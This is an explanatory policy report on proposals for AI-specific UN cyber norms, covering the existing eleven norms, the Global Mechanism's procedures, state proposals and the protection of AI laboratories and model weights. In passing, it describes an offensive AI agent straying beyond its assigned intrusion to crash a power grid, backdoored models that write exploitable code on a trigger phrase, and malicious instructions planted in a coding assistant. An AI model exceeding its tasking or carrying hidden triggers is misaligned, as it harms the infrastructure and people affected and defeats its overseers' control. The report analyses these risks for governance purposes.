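# Proposals for AI-specific norms of responsible state behavior in cyberspace

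## Which rules for state conduct in cyberspace already exist, and how is a new one added?

Norms of responsible state behavior in cyberspace are voluntary expectations about what governments should and should not do to each other's computer systems. All 193 UN member states accept eleven such norms, which experts from twenty governments wrote in 2015. None of them mentions artificial intelligence. AI models can now find software flaws and carry out large parts of a break-in, and some governments, research institutes and mixed groups of companies and civil society organizations want norms that deal with AI directly. The four main proposals are to spare AI laboratories and data centers from attack, keep a human in control of AI systems that attack, disclose the vulnerabilities that AI finds, and stop models with strong hacking ability from spreading. The main way to add a norm to the existing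 eleven is through the Global Mechanism, a UN body that began work in 2026 and makes every decision by consensus.

### Norms, treaties and international law

The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015), which contains the eleven norms, describes them as voluntary and non-binding. Norms reflect the international community's expectations and set a standard by which other states can judge a government's activities and intentions. The report adds that norms do not forbid anything that international law otherwise allows.

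A state that breaks a treaty it has ratified commits a legal wrong, while a state that breaks only a norm does not. States affirmed in 2013 that international law, including the UN Charter, applies in cyberspace, according to *The UN's New Global Mechanism on Cybersecurity*, an analysis from the European think tank interface. In the UN General Assembly's *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025), they reaffirmed the Charter's ban on the threat or use of force and the principle that no state may intervene in another's internal affairs, by digital means or otherwise. They added that norms neither replace nor alter these obligations.

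One operation can therefore break both a norm and the law. If a state's hackers shut down a foreign power grid, the victim can complain that they ignored the norm on critical infrastructure and that they used force or intervened unlawfully. The legal complaint carries more weight but is harder to make, because governments disagree on what the law requires. *Unpacking the United Nations Open-Ended Working Group on ICT* (Dominioni and Persi Paoli, 2026), a study from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists sovereignty, humanitarian law and due diligence (a state's duty to act against harm that starts on its territory) among the open points. Some governments would prefer binding rules, and Russia's delegation pressed for them again in July 2026, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by the Russian association NAMIB.

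Devanny (2025), in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?*, thinks that states violate the voluntary norms so routinely that the process of negotiating them loses credibility. He points to the growth of cybercrime since 2015 and to hackers who gain access to foreign infrastructure ahead of a conflict. He argues that diplomats negotiate the norms while military and intelligence services protect their own interests or carry on as before. Meyer (2026), an adviser to the NGO ICT4Peace, is more sympathetic in *Global Cyber Security* but concedes much of this, citing malware in power grids, transport controls and water systems. He still sees value in a standing forum where states can call out violations. Neither author can show how states would have behaved without the norms, so the evidence is about as consistent with a weak effect as with no effect.

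### The eleven norms

UN documents use the term "ICTs" (information and communications technologies) where most people would say "cyber". The table shortens all eleven norms but keeps more of the wording of (c) and (f) to (k), because the AI proposals build on them.

| Norm | What states should do |
|---|---|
| (a) Cooperation | Work together on measures that make ICTs more stable and secure, and prevent harmful practices. |
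| (b) Incidents | Weigh all relevant information after an incident, including its context, its consequences and the difficulty of proving who did it. |
| (c) Territory | Not knowingly allow anyone to use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts using ICTs". |
| (d) Crime and terrorism | Exchange information, assist each other and prosecute terrorist and criminal use of ICTs. |
| (e) Human rights | Respect human rights online, including privacy and freedom of expression. |
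| (f) Attacks on critical infrastructure | Not conduct or knowingly support ICT activity that violates their obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or otherwise impairs its use and operation in serving the public. |
| (g) Protection of critical infrastructure | Take appropriate measures to protect their own critical infrastructure from ICT threats. |
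| (h) Requests for help | Respond to appropriate requests from a state whose critical infrastructure is under malicious ICT attack, and to requests to curb such activity when it comes from their own territory, with due regard for sovereignty. |
| (i) Supply chain and malicious tools | Take reasonable steps to keep the supply chain sound, so that users can trust ICT products. Seek to prevent the spread of malicious ICT tools and techniques, and stop anyone from exploiting harmful functions hidden in products. |
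| (j) Vulnerabilities | Encourage responsible reporting of ICT vulnerabilities, and share information on the available remedies. |
| (k) Emergency response teams | Not harm, or knowingly support harm to, the information systems of another state's authorized emergency response teams, and not use their own teams for malicious international activity. |

Norms (c) and (f) apply only to breaches of international law, so a government that considers its operation lawful can claim to respect both. Norm (k) has no such condition. It puts the systems of teams that respond to cyber incidents off limits, although the experts' general remark about lawful action still applies. Norm (f) is further weakened because each state decides for itself which of its infrastructure is critical, as states confirmed in 2025. What the norm protects therefore differs from country to country, and outsiders may not know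 exactly what is covered. The experts of 2015 suggested that states tell each other which categories they regard as critical, but that too is voluntary.

The word "knowingly" in norm (c) means governments don't have to monitor everything on their networks. Norm (i) calls only for an effort ("seek to prevent"). Norm (j), which is weaker still, calls on states to encourage reporting but doesn't specify what a government should do with a flaw that its own intelligence service has found.

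States can also broaden an existing norm instead of adding a twelfth. In the UN General Assembly's 2025 report, they did this with norm (i) by proposing safeguards against the misuse of commercial hacking tools, which the norm's 2015 wording does not mention. They also proposed steps to ensure that governments and companies develop, buy, export and use such tools in line with international law. Broadening the norm was evidently easier than agreeing on a new one, and anyone who wants the existing norms to cover AI could use the same method.

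A related project is the implementation checklist, a draft list of practical steps for each norm. The chair of the previous negotiations wrote the first version, and states attached a later one to the United Nations progress report of July 2024. Under the steps for norm (f), a government should first decide which sectors it regards as critical. It should then adopt policies and laws to ensure that its own operations against foreign infrastructure comply with the norm and undergo review and oversight, and it should cooperate with other states on infrastructure that serves several countries. Under the steps for norm (c), a state that suffers an attack should notify the state the attack came from. The notified state should acknowledge receipt, which does not mean it accepts the accusation, and make reasonable efforts to help establish what happened.

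The checklist is voluntary, as are the norms it is meant to help states put into practice. States had hoped to agree on a version by July 2025, but they missed that date and passed the checklist on to the Global Mechanism "with a view to its finalization". Meyer counts the checklist among the achievements of the talks, while interface cites it as an example of states' failure to agree. The second reading is closer to the documents, since states only took note of a draft.

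### How a text becomes a UN norm

The General Assembly first took up the subject in 1998, on Russia's initiative. From 2004 it set up six Groups of Governmental Experts, small bodies that met behind closed doors, and four of them agreed on a report. In 2018 rival resolutions created the sixth expert group and the first Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which any member state could join. Both reported in 2021. According to UNIDIR's *Regular Institutional Dialogue* (2026), running two processes at once strained the resources of smaller states in particular, and many governments asked for a single process. A second OEWG met from 2021 to July 2025 and agreed at its close to replace these temporary groups with the permanent Global Mechanism.

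A new norm begins as a proposal. According to Grigsby's *The 2015 GGE Report*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had been promoting a series of norms before the experts adopted them in 2015. China, Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan had put forward a rival text, an international code of conduct for information security, but the experts gave it only one sentence, in which they "noted" it.

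Under the Global Mechanism, a government can submit a working paper with its proposed wording, alone or with partners, and argue for it at the yearly plenary session, where every member state may speak. It can also take the idea to one of two smaller thematic groups, where outside experts brief the delegates, who then discuss specific issues in detail. These groups are informal and cannot adopt anything, but their facilitators may, after consulting states, send draft recommendations to the plenary. If the plenary accepts a text, it goes into a report to the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and international security, and then to the Assembly itself.

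The Assembly's endorsement extends a norm to all member states, but does not make it legally binding. The 2015 norms were a recommendation by twenty governments until the Assembly endorsed them, and in a series of resolutions all member states then agreed to let the reports guide their use of ICTs. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the Assembly did the same for the report of the second OEWG in resolution 80/16.

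The hard part is getting a proposal through the plenary, which comes earlier. The Mechanism is a subsidiary body of the Assembly and follows its rules of procedure, but it has a stricter rule for decisions and takes all of them by consensus. Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism* summarizes the chair's explanation of this rule at the first meetings. A text passes if no state formally objects, even if some dislike it, and any one state can block it. A proposal now has to get past 193 governments, whereas in 2015 it had to satisfy twenty experts meeting in private.

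Negotiators work within this rule by choosing words that show how far states agree. States "reaffirm" what they have agreed on, and "note" a proposal when they agree only that it exists. The UN General Assembly's 2025 report also lists ideas "with varying levels of support from States", so a proposal can appear in an agreed document without committing any state to it. Several possible new norms were still under discussion when that report came out. Dominioni and Persi Paoli counted 3,210 statements and 198 working papers, on all topics, over the life of the second OEWG, which ended with the same number of norms as it began with.

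### The Global Mechanism

The 2015 expert group wrote that "additional norms could be developed over time". States reaffirmed that sentence in 2025, and it carries over to the Mechanism. A 2024 draft of the Mechanism's founding text, published in Digital Watch's *Elements for the Open-Ended Action-Oriented Permanent Mechanism on ICT Security*, more explicitly gave it the job of developing the existing framework further and, "if necessary", changing the rules or drawing up additional ones.

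So new norms are within its remit, but nobody has instructed it to produce any. The wording on new norms also weakened slightly. In their 2024 progress report, states made a separate recommendation to continue discussing possible additional norms. The 2025 final report recommends only that they continue discussing "rules, norms and principles", and it lists additional norms among the ideas with varying levels of support. States agreed that they could develop new norms and implement existing ones in parallel, which answers the objection that one must wait for the other, but they remain split over which deserves priority.

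The plenary meets for one week a year and covers five topics: threats, norms, international law, confidence-building measures (steps such as a shared directory of emergency contacts) and capacity building (helping states acquire the skills and institutions they need). The first thematic group addresses specific security challenges, drawing on all five topics, and the second deals with capacity building. The two groups share a second week of meetings each year. States can also create additional temporary groups by consensus.

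This schedule runs in five-year cycles. Each cycle has two two-year phases, according to GPD (2026), a civil society organization, followed by a review conference that decides how many thematic groups to keep and what they should cover. Digital Watch's *UN launches Global Mechanism on ICT security, elects chair for 2026–2027* dates the first conference to 2030, which fits a cycle that began in 2026, while Meyer gives 2031 as a provisional date.

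The Global Mechanism started slowly. At its organizational session in March 2026, El Salvador took the chair for two years, but the session ended without agreement on an agenda or on who should run the thematic groups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. At the first plenary, from 20 to 24 July, one delegation was still asking for flexibility on how to organize the groups, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*. The UN has scheduled the groups' first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

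Companies, universities and NGOs can take part but cannot make decisions. An organization that applies for accreditation gets it for the whole cycle unless a state objects. It may then attend plenaries and review conferences, submit papers, and speak in a session reserved for such organizations. It may also speak after states in other sessions if the chair allows it and time permits. A state that objects must tell the chair but need not give a reason. The chair then has up to three months to consult informally, and without consensus the organization stays out. Canada and Chile, in a paper backed by 42 states, had proposed that objectors publish their reasons and that a majority vote settle disputed cases, but other states refused. This is a practical handicap for AI norms, because private laboratories hold most of the knowledge about what the models can do, and a single government can keep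 a laboratory out of the plenary. The thematic groups offer another way to take part, since the experts who brief them come from a pool that states nominate.

### Four terms from AI and cyber security

States have already discussed AI as a threat in these negotiations. In their 2025 report, they noted that large language models had made malicious activity easier for newcomers, for instance through AI-generated malware, and stressed the need to secure AI systems and their training data. Both points are in the chapter on threats, and the chapter on norms contains nothing about AI.

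A **frontier model** is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at its time. A model can lose this label within a year as more capable models appear. For cyber norms, it is often more useful to ask whether a model is cyber-capable, meaning that it can find or exploit software flaws or run large parts of an intrusion. Older models may well meet this definition.

**Model weights** are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. They are stored as computer files, and anyone who copies the files can run the model on suitable hardware, outside the developer's control. Some developers publish their models' weights. These models are called open-weight, and their developers cannot recall the copies.

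An **offensive cyber agent** is an AI system that chooses and carries out the steps of a cyber operation with little or no human input. A person might tell it to get into a certain network, and the agent then looks for a weakness, tries an attack and adjusts based on the result. Ordinary malware follows instructions its author wrote in advance, but an agent makes choices along the way, so the people who launched it may not know beforehand which systems it will touch.

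A **zero-day** is a software vulnerability that the maker does not yet know about, and so has had zero days to fix. Whoever finds one can report it so that the maker can fix it for everyone, or keep it for use in an attack. A government that keeps one also leaves its own citizens' copies of the software vulnerable.

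## Who is asking for AI-specific norms, and what gap do they see?

China has made the most direct request. On 21 July 2026, the second day of the Global Mechanism's first plenary, its delegation asked for new norms on AI's effect on cybersecurity, which it put first, and on data security, critical infrastructure and supply chains. The delegate said that AI was changing both attack and defense, and that states should establish "a barrier for the frontier AI models" to guard against the security and geopolitical risks of combining AI with cyber capabilities. China hoped that the thematic group on specific challenges would seriously consider its proposal.

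### What China means by a "barrier"

The quotation comes from the United Nations transcript, an unofficial record produced by speech-recognition software. A "barrier" could be a cap on how capable models may become, a ban on exporting them, or safety controls that developers build into them. China's written texts suggest safety controls. In *Remarks of MFA Coordinator for Cyber and Digital Affairs Wang Lei*, Wang (2026), speaking for China's foreign ministry in Geneva on 4 May, made almost the same request, that states "ensure that frontier AI models are developed with appropriate guardrails", followed by the same warning about security and geopolitical risks. The two passages are so close that "barrier" is very probably an interpreter's choice for "guardrail". The chair's statement from China's World Artificial Intelligence Conference, published four days before the debate, similarly called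 on countries to strengthen safeguards for frontier models, according to MLex's *China AI summit chair's statement backs global AI cooperation* (2026).

In AI development, a guardrail is a control that stops a model from doing harm, such as training it to refuse requests for malware or running a filter that blocks them. China has not said which controls it has in mind, which models would need them or who would check. Its most concrete idea is in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), which the delegation submitted to the plenary. The paper calls for global standards and a global system for testing large AI models and rating their risk. The state newspaper Global Times, in *China calls for equal AI sovereignty via position paper to UN* (2026), described these as ratings of cybersecurity risk. The paper's English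 text mentions only "risk levels", so the tests might cover hacking ability alone or every danger a model poses.

Wang's speech also shows what prompted the request. He complained that an American company he did not name had released a model with exceptional cyber capabilities and let only a small group of companies and institutions test it. In his view, this replaced national rules with corporate ones and global governance with "small-circle governance." He also cited media reports that frontier models had already played a part in cyber operations against critical infrastructure during a regional conflict.

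The complaint is in tension with the request. A company that gives a dangerous model only to chosen testers is already applying a safeguard, probably one of the more effective ones. China objects to that restriction because it leaves other countries' networks exposed to a tool they cannot examine. Both concerns are reasonable, but a rule that addressed one could easily make the other worse. Common tests might ease the conflict by letting a government learn what a foreign model can do without receiving a copy. They would not help it find vulnerabilities in its own networks, as the chosen testers could in theirs.

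It is also unclear how much the AI request matters to Beijing. The ministry's own announcement, *China Releases Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance* (2026), presents "digital sovereignty" as the new idea, by which China means that each country may choose its own path in AI, and its own suppliers, without pressure to take sides. It mentions AI risks and the need to update the rules, but not guardrails or model tests. China has, however, changed its mind about where such a discussion belongs. In the last months of the OEWG, the ministry warned that a future body organized around specific issues, such as resilience, would gradually abandon the agreed framework. A year later, China was asking the group on specific issues to take up AI.

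China's two lists of critical infrastructure include neither data centers nor AI laboratories. Its delegate listed energy, transport, water, finance, public services and e-government, and the position paper adds the defense industry. The delegate also appears to have said that states should not steal key data from each other's critical infrastructure, but the transcript is garbled at that point and the position paper mentions only sabotage. A ban on theft would go well beyond norm (f), which covers damage and impairment.

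### Iran's list and its plan for a compilation

Later in the same debate, Iran named three areas for new norms: data security, including for cross-border data; the accountability of private companies; and the use of ICTs for "unilateral coercive measures", the usual UN term for sanctions that states impose without the Security Council. The transcript introduces the list with "inter-area", probably a mishearing of "inter alia", which would mean Iran did not intend the list to be complete.

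Iran's list of proposed norms does not mention AI, even though that morning, in the debate on threats, Iran had described attacks on its own AI infrastructure. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate accused the United States and Israel of combining cyber operations with physical strikes on telecommunications facilities, data centers and AI infrastructure, and spoke of more than 100 cyberattacks a day in February 2026. These are Iran's own figures, and Israel dismissed its claims as false. Iran did not ask for a norm to protect such sites. Its proposed norm on private companies could in principle cover AI developers, but the firms it complained about were satellite, hardware and social media companies.

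Iran's other proposal was procedural. It argued that states had agreed to develop new norms and implement the old ones in parallel, but that only implementation had a process, the checklist. It therefore asked the chair to draft a single text compiling the new norms that states have proposed, drawing on the annex to the 2021 Chair's summary of the first OEWG. States would then work on the draft in the plenary and the thematic groups. Once a chair's text exists, delegations tend to argue about its wording instead of whether to have one, which may be why Iran wants it and others may not.

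Iran supported the request by claiming that the Mechanism's founding text "explicitly assigns" it the task of elaborating additional norms. That is a generous reading if the final text kept the words "if necessary" from the 2024 draft, because states could then argue that new norms are not necessary.

Iran's plan could be a setback for AI norms. The 2021 annex dates from before chatbots built on large language models reached the public, so a draft based on it would start with older demands. Iran also wants the Mechanism to deal with threats that states have already identified before new ones. China and Iran both want new norms, but Iran's order of work would put China's first issue near the end.

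### What states suggested before 2026

The OEWG of 2021–2025 could have written AI norms. Its mandate, which the United Nations' 2025 final report repeats, allowed states to change the existing norms or add to them if necessary, and included data security among the threats to study. But according to RUSI's *UN Norms*, a commentary from the British defense think tank, states proposed only two new norms in these talks, one on access to information technology and the other on countermeasures, the steps a state may take against another that has wronged it. Neither was about AI, and states did not adopt them.

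The AI suggestions of those years concerned the chapter on threats instead. The article *AI In Cyber And The UN’s Role In Competitive Global Disorder* describes a split in which the European Union and several developing countries wanted to prioritize emerging AI threats. The United States and Israel opposed any detailed treatment, arguing that the subject lay outside the mandate of the OEWG and its successor. The result was a short passage on AI, which states accepted in 2025. Digital Watch noted that some countries were disappointed at the close of those talks with the balance between implementing old norms and developing new ones.

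By July 2026 a few more delegations were linking AI to the norms themselves. Morocco said that the list should not be "set in stone", gave AI as a reason, and invited the thematic groups to present concrete proposals for enriching it. (In the transcript the speaker says "Bangladesh", but the chair had called on Morocco.) Thailand was open to additional norms on emerging threats, as long as they did not demand more than poorer states can deliver or become a way to shut those states out of technology. Colombia thought the existing norms were broad and flexible enough for a changing environment, but did not rule out further principles for emerging technologies. None of the three proposed wording for a new norm or principle.

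Other governments wanted to discuss AI without writing norms for it. Switzerland asked that the Mechanism's work on implementing the existing norms cover the malicious use of AI against critical infrastructure, the poisoning of training data, and the manipulation of AI systems. New Zealand warned against duplicating other UN work on AI and wanted the Mechanism only to build a shared understanding of what AI means for cybersecurity.

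### Proposals from researchers and companies

RUSI's commentary argues most plainly that the norms are out of date. It calls them products of their time that take no account of cloud computing, big data or AI, and recommends a technology "refresh" through the Global Mechanism. Yet neither of the two norms it sketches concerns AI. One would have states refrain in peacetime from placing malware in another country's infrastructure for later use, and the other would have them refrain from stealing intellectual property by cyber means for commercial benefit. RUSI evidently thinks the largest gaps in the norms are espionage and offensive operations, which governments kept out of the negotiations, and that the omission of newer technology is a smaller problem.

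UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026) instead draws lessons from the ICT security talks for future discussions of military AI, including on accountability and confidence building. This approach would carry the cyber norms over into separate talks on AI rather than add anything on AI to the list of cyber norms.

The heads of two leading AI companies brought requests to a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards for measuring what frontier models can do, fast reporting of AI incidents, and secure channels for governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts to share newly found vulnerabilities. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as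 a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, together with systems for evaluating models and verifying compliance. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one.

Most of this concerns institutions and standards, and little of it covers what one state may do to another's computers. Altman's channels come closest to the existing norms, since norm (j) already encourages vulnerability reporting. Common standards for measuring capabilities resemble what China proposed in July, so an American company and the Chinese government may agree that tests are needed but disagree about who should run them.

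### Do the eleven norms already cover AI?

Those who see a gap point to AI's speed, scale and autonomy, and to its concentration in a few companies. In the July debate, the International Committee of the Red Cross warned that AI would increase the speed, scale and potential harm of cyber operations, with a risk of indiscriminate attacks and uncontrolled escalation. Wang argued that AI leaves less time to respond to an attack, which makes it easier for governments to misjudge each other.

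AI's speed and scale strain the existing norms but don't create new gaps in them. Under norm (b), states should weigh all relevant information after an incident, and norm (h) depends on a victim having time to ask for help and someone answering. A government that lets software strike back within seconds can't properly weigh the information or seek help, but norm (b) still applies to it, and it falls short of that norm. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role* describes a long-standing view among cyber operators that their tools must work "at the speed of cyberspace", and warns that this leaves no room for a person to consider policy. Similarly, norm (j) already failed in 2015 to address the flaws that intelligence services keep for themselves, and this omission becomes more harmful if AI finds far more vulnerabilities.

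Autonomy is harder to fit into the existing norms, because some of them, such as (c) and (f), depend partly on what a government knew or intended. An agent that picks its own route through a network can cause damage that nobody ordered or foresaw. Concentration is a problem because the norms address states, while private companies build the most capable models and decide who may use them. China argues in its position paper that private governance should not replace state governance. This is partly a bid for influence over American companies, but it is also true that the norms reach a company only through its government.

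In July, Brazil made the main argument against the need for AI-specific norms. Its delegate said that the existing norms had stayed relevant through a decade of rapid change because their drafters had focused "on actions rather than on specific technologies". A rule against damaging a hospital's systems, for example, does not need rewriting each time attackers find a new way to damage them. *AI In Cyber And The UN's Role* similarly argues that AI requires no renegotiation as long as the existing instruments focus on behavior and intent. It also calls on governments to set new standards and safeguards for AI-enhanced cyber capabilities, so it opposes reopening the framework but leaves room for AI rules within it. Brazil did not reject new norms either, and said that the Mechanism had room for both tasks as long as there was consensus.

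The best evidence for Brazil's view is that states extended norm (i) to commercial hacking tools in 2025 without rewriting it. Still, norms about actions cover a new technology only when people use it for an action that the experts listed in 2015, and they work badly when their wording depends on intent but a machine made the choice. Whether AI needs its own norms therefore depends on the act in question.

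### A power grid and a set of model weights

If a government told an AI agent to break into a neighboring country's power grid and cut the supply, and the agent did so without further help, norm (f) would cover the attack because the government conducted the operation and it disrupted a grid that serves the public. It would make no difference whether a person or a model chose the flaw to exploit. The neighbor could ask other states for help under norm (h), and if the agent worked through servers in a third country, norm (c) says that country should not knowingly let it continue. The attacker could claim that its operation was lawful, but it could claim the same about an attack by human hackers. A new norm against AI attacks on power grids would add nothing, and it might suggest that ordinary attacks on power grids are less serious.

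This result is weaker in two variations of the story. If the agent only plants malware for later use, nothing is damaged or impaired yet, so norm (f) does not clearly apply. RUSI's norm on placing malware in peacetime would close that gap, which exists for human hackers too. If the government sent the agent to get a ministry's email and the agent strayed into the grid and crashed it, the government could say it never intended the damage. Norm (f) also covers impairing infrastructure that serves the public, and that part may not depend on intent, but states have not settled the point. AI does make a difference in this second case, and the proposal to keep a human in control of offensive agents tries to address it.

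Suppose the same government has its agent copy a frontier model's weights from a laboratory abroad. The laboratory keeps its files and its systems still work. Norm (f) offers little protection, because few people would call copying a file damage or impairment, and the laboratory may not be on its government's list of critical infrastructure. Norm (c) applies only to internationally wrongful acts, and governments disagree on whether spying in a foreign network is one. Under norm (i), states should prevent the spread of malicious tools, but a general-purpose model that can also write attack code is not clearly a malicious tool. If the laboratory is on the list, its own government should protect it under norm (g), but that norm does not cover the thief's conduct. Norm (f) would apply only once the thief used the copied model to attack something, and by then the weights could not be recovered.

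This gap predates frontier models. According to RUSI, UN negotiations routinely exclude espionage because the subject is too sensitive for the major powers. AI makes that omission more serious, because a spy who steals model weights has a working model as soon as he finds enough hardware to run it, whereas one who steals turbine plans still has to build the turbine.

The closest thing to a rule is a pledge that the United States and China made in 2015, outside the UN. Each promised not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets and other business information to give its companies a commercial advantage. The G20 group of large economies endorsed the idea. The pledge left both governments free to spy for national security. It collapsed within months, partly because China counted the theft of purely commercial technology as a matter of national security too. A frontier model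 with strong hacking ability is both a commercial product and a security asset, so a government that stole one could even more easily justify the theft on national security grounds.

Defenders of the existing list could reply that states need only broaden norm (f), by naming AI laboratories as critical infrastructure and treating theft as a form of harm. China's apparent remark about stealing key data is a partial step toward this. Broadening the norm would avoid adding a twelfth, but governments that want to keep spying would recognize it as a new commitment and would probably resist it just as hard.

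### Five questions for any proposed norm

The proposals so far range from model tests to sanctions, and many are little more than topics. These questions help compare them and come up again in the sections on the four main candidates.

1. What act does it forbid or require? RUSI's norm on malware names an act, so a diplomat can tell what compliance would look like. China's guardrails do not yet pass this test, because nobody has said which controls a state would have to require, or for which models.
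2. Whom does it bind? All norms are addressed to states, but a rule on frontier models would mean real work only for the few governments whose companies build them. The others could support it at no cost, and a large number of supporters would then reveal little about its chances.
3. What does it add to the eleven norms and to international law? A ban on AI attacks on power grids adds nothing. A rule against copying model weights would add a good deal, since it would be the first UN cyber norm to restrict espionage.
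4. Could anyone see a breach? A blackout is obvious, even if the culprit is not. A copied file can go unnoticed for good. RUSI considers outside inspection, a cyber version of the International Atomic Energy Agency, technically difficult and politically unacceptable.
5. Why would a strong state keep it? RUSI's view is that no major power is willing to renounce offensive cyber operations, and the pledge of 2015 failed although both governments had made it freely. A norm that asks a strong state to give up something useful has to give it something in return, such as safety for its own laboratories, and the state has to believe that its rivals will hold back as well.

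## Should AI laboratories, model weights and data centers be off limits to state cyber operations?

A norm that put AI laboratories off limits would have to name the acts it forbids, and proposals for protecting AI usually combine several. A government can disrupt a data center or a training run (the weeks or months of computation that produce a model). It can steal the model's weights. It can also secretly corrupt a model, or the data that goes into it, so that the model appears to work but has a flaw only the attacker knows about. Existing norms treat these acts very differently, and governments have stronger reasons to keep stealing than to keep corrupting. The case for a new norm is therefore strongest for secret corruption. For disruption, states mostly need a clearer reading of norm (f), and a ban on theft would probably fail even if states agreed to it.

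### How the existing norms apply

The existing norms cover disruption best, because norm (f) applies both to damaging critical infrastructure and to impairing its service to the public. Suppose a government's hackers shut down a data center that processes payments for several banks. It hardly matters whether anyone has designated data centers as critical infrastructure, because the attack interrupts the banks' services. The 2021 United Nations expert guidance includes financial services, energy and telecommunications among its examples of critical infrastructure.

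A training run is a harder case. The public does not use a model until the laboratory finishes training it, so stopping the run impairs no public service. Only the norm's prohibition on damage could apply, and only if the laboratory's government counts the laboratory as critical infrastructure. Even then, developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so an attack that sets them back two days costs money without clearly damaging anything.

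Norms (g) and (h), on protecting critical infrastructure and answering requests for help, depend on the same choice by the home government, so neither covers a laboratory that its government does not regard as critical. The 2021 guidance softens this a little by adding that its list of example sectors does not condone attacks on sectors missing from it. Diplomats can cite this in a complaint, but it commits rival states to very little.

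Theft falls outside norm (f), as the example of the copied weights showed. The underlying reason is that international law contains no general ban on peacetime spying, and the norms do not restrict lawful action. A state could argue that every intrusion into its networks violates its sovereignty, but the same rule would restrict its own intelligence service. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a recurring trade-off between treating sovereignty as a strict rule, which protects a state from foreign intrusion, and rejecting or limiting that rule, which keeps the state free to operate in foreign networks. The trade-off is probably sharpest for the United States, because its companies own many of the weights worth stealing and its agencies are among the most capable at operating in other countries' networks.

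Naming laboratories as critical infrastructure would affect theft only by letting a government ask another state to curb a theft under way from that state's territory, because norm (h) refers to "malicious ICT acts" without requiring damage. Such a request would help against criminals, or against spies who route the stolen files through a third country, but not if the government that received it employed the thieves.

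Secret corruption also fits norm (f) badly, since a poisoned model keeps answering questions and its owner may notice nothing. Norm (i), on the supply chain, fits better because it calls on states to seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions", whether or not the product has been designated critical infrastructure. The 2021 guidance counts backdoors (hidden ways into a system) among these functions and suggests that states prohibit their introduction. The experts probably had routers and software in mind, but a model that writes exploitable code whenever it sees a certain phrase also has a harmful hidden function. However, norm (i) only calls on states to try to prevent the use of such functions and does not forbid them from planting one themselves.

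*The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an incident that shows the possible scale of such attacks. In July 2025 an attacker slipped malicious instructions into Amazon Q Developer, a coding assistant, and a widely used marketplace distributed the altered version as the official product. The extension had 964,000 installations. The instructions failed to run only because they contained a syntax error, which a patient intelligence service would presumably have caught. The report does not link the attacker to any government, and the attack altered the software around a model, not the model's weights.

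### Naming AI as critical infrastructure

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants the US president to name AI as a critical infrastructure sector. American law reserves that term for systems whose loss would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the economy, or public health and safety. CISA, the government's cybersecurity agency, has proposed four tests for adding a sector. Its parts should perform a common function, disrupting it should be debilitating, existing rules should leave a gap, and the sector should benefit from closer coordination with the government. Americans for Responsible Innovation thinks AI passes these tests. It defines the sector broadly to include model developers, data centers, chip design and manufacturing, and the platforms that deliver AI to customers.

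Naming the sector would give it a lead agency, incident reporting duties and common security standards. These are domestic measures, and the report doesn't propose an international norm. The effort might not succeed. CISA had proposed evaluating space systems and the bioeconomy as possible sectors, but the president left both out when he renewed the list in 2024. Senior officials said that space was already part of too many other sectors and that the risks to the bioeconomy were not distinctive enough. The group answers the objection about distinctiveness by arguing that poisoned training data and stolen weights have no parallel elsewhere. The objection about overlap is harder to answer, since the report itself describes how AI is spreading through finance, energy, defense and government.

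In *After Mythos*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Rosen and Covino responded to Anthropic's disclosure that it had judged the hacking ability of its Claude Mythos Preview model too dangerous for a public release. They want the American government to protect model weights against theft and sabotage, with technical standards for high-security data centers and voluntary threat detection by the National Security Agency. They do not call for a new critical sector or an international norm. They also want American intelligence to track rival countries' computing infrastructure, model capabilities and research pipelines as a top priority, which suggests why a norm would be awkward. A government that followed both recommendations would guard its own laboratories while spying on China's, which is a coherent policy but incompatible with a promise not to spy on laboratories.

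Those who do want an international rule mostly want it to protect buildings and services. SMEX, a digital rights organization based in Beirut, argues that data centers should not be lawful targets in war. In the July debate at the Global Mechanism, according to the United Nations transcript, Pakistan called for clear international commitments that critical infrastructure is off limits in peace and in conflict. It named healthcare, energy and water but not AI laboratories. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) recommends that states, companies and others use the Global Mechanism to discuss protecting infrastructure and data that have both military and civilian uses. None of the three proposes a norm against copying model weights.

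A state that wants norms (f) to (h) to cover its AI industry can act alone, by designating the industry as critical and telling other governments. Britain did this for data centers in September 2024. Other states don't have to agree with the designation or take it seriously. If the United States listed every chip factory, model and delivery platform, and China and Russia responded with equally long lists, norm (f) would cover so much that breaches would become routine. A shorter list would carry more weight, such as one limited to the data centers that run public services and perhaps the few laboratories whose models those services can't do without.

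### How well laboratories guard their weights

Without a norm against theft, only a laboratory's own defenses protect its model weights from foreign intelligence services. The best-known scale for these defenses, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, has five security levels, each designed for a stronger attacker. The first level should stop amateurs, and the second should stop professionals looking for easy targets. The third should hold against criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, the fourth against routine operations by leading state hacking services, and the fifth against those services' highest-priority operations.

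RAND focused on weights because they embody everything a developer has spent on data, algorithms and computing power. It warned that if models became much more capable, laboratories would need to invest far more in security than they seemed likely to. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, RAND also found that research on protecting data centers against the most sophisticated attacks was underdeveloped. Only the top two security levels matter for a norm between states, and those were the furthest from being achieved.

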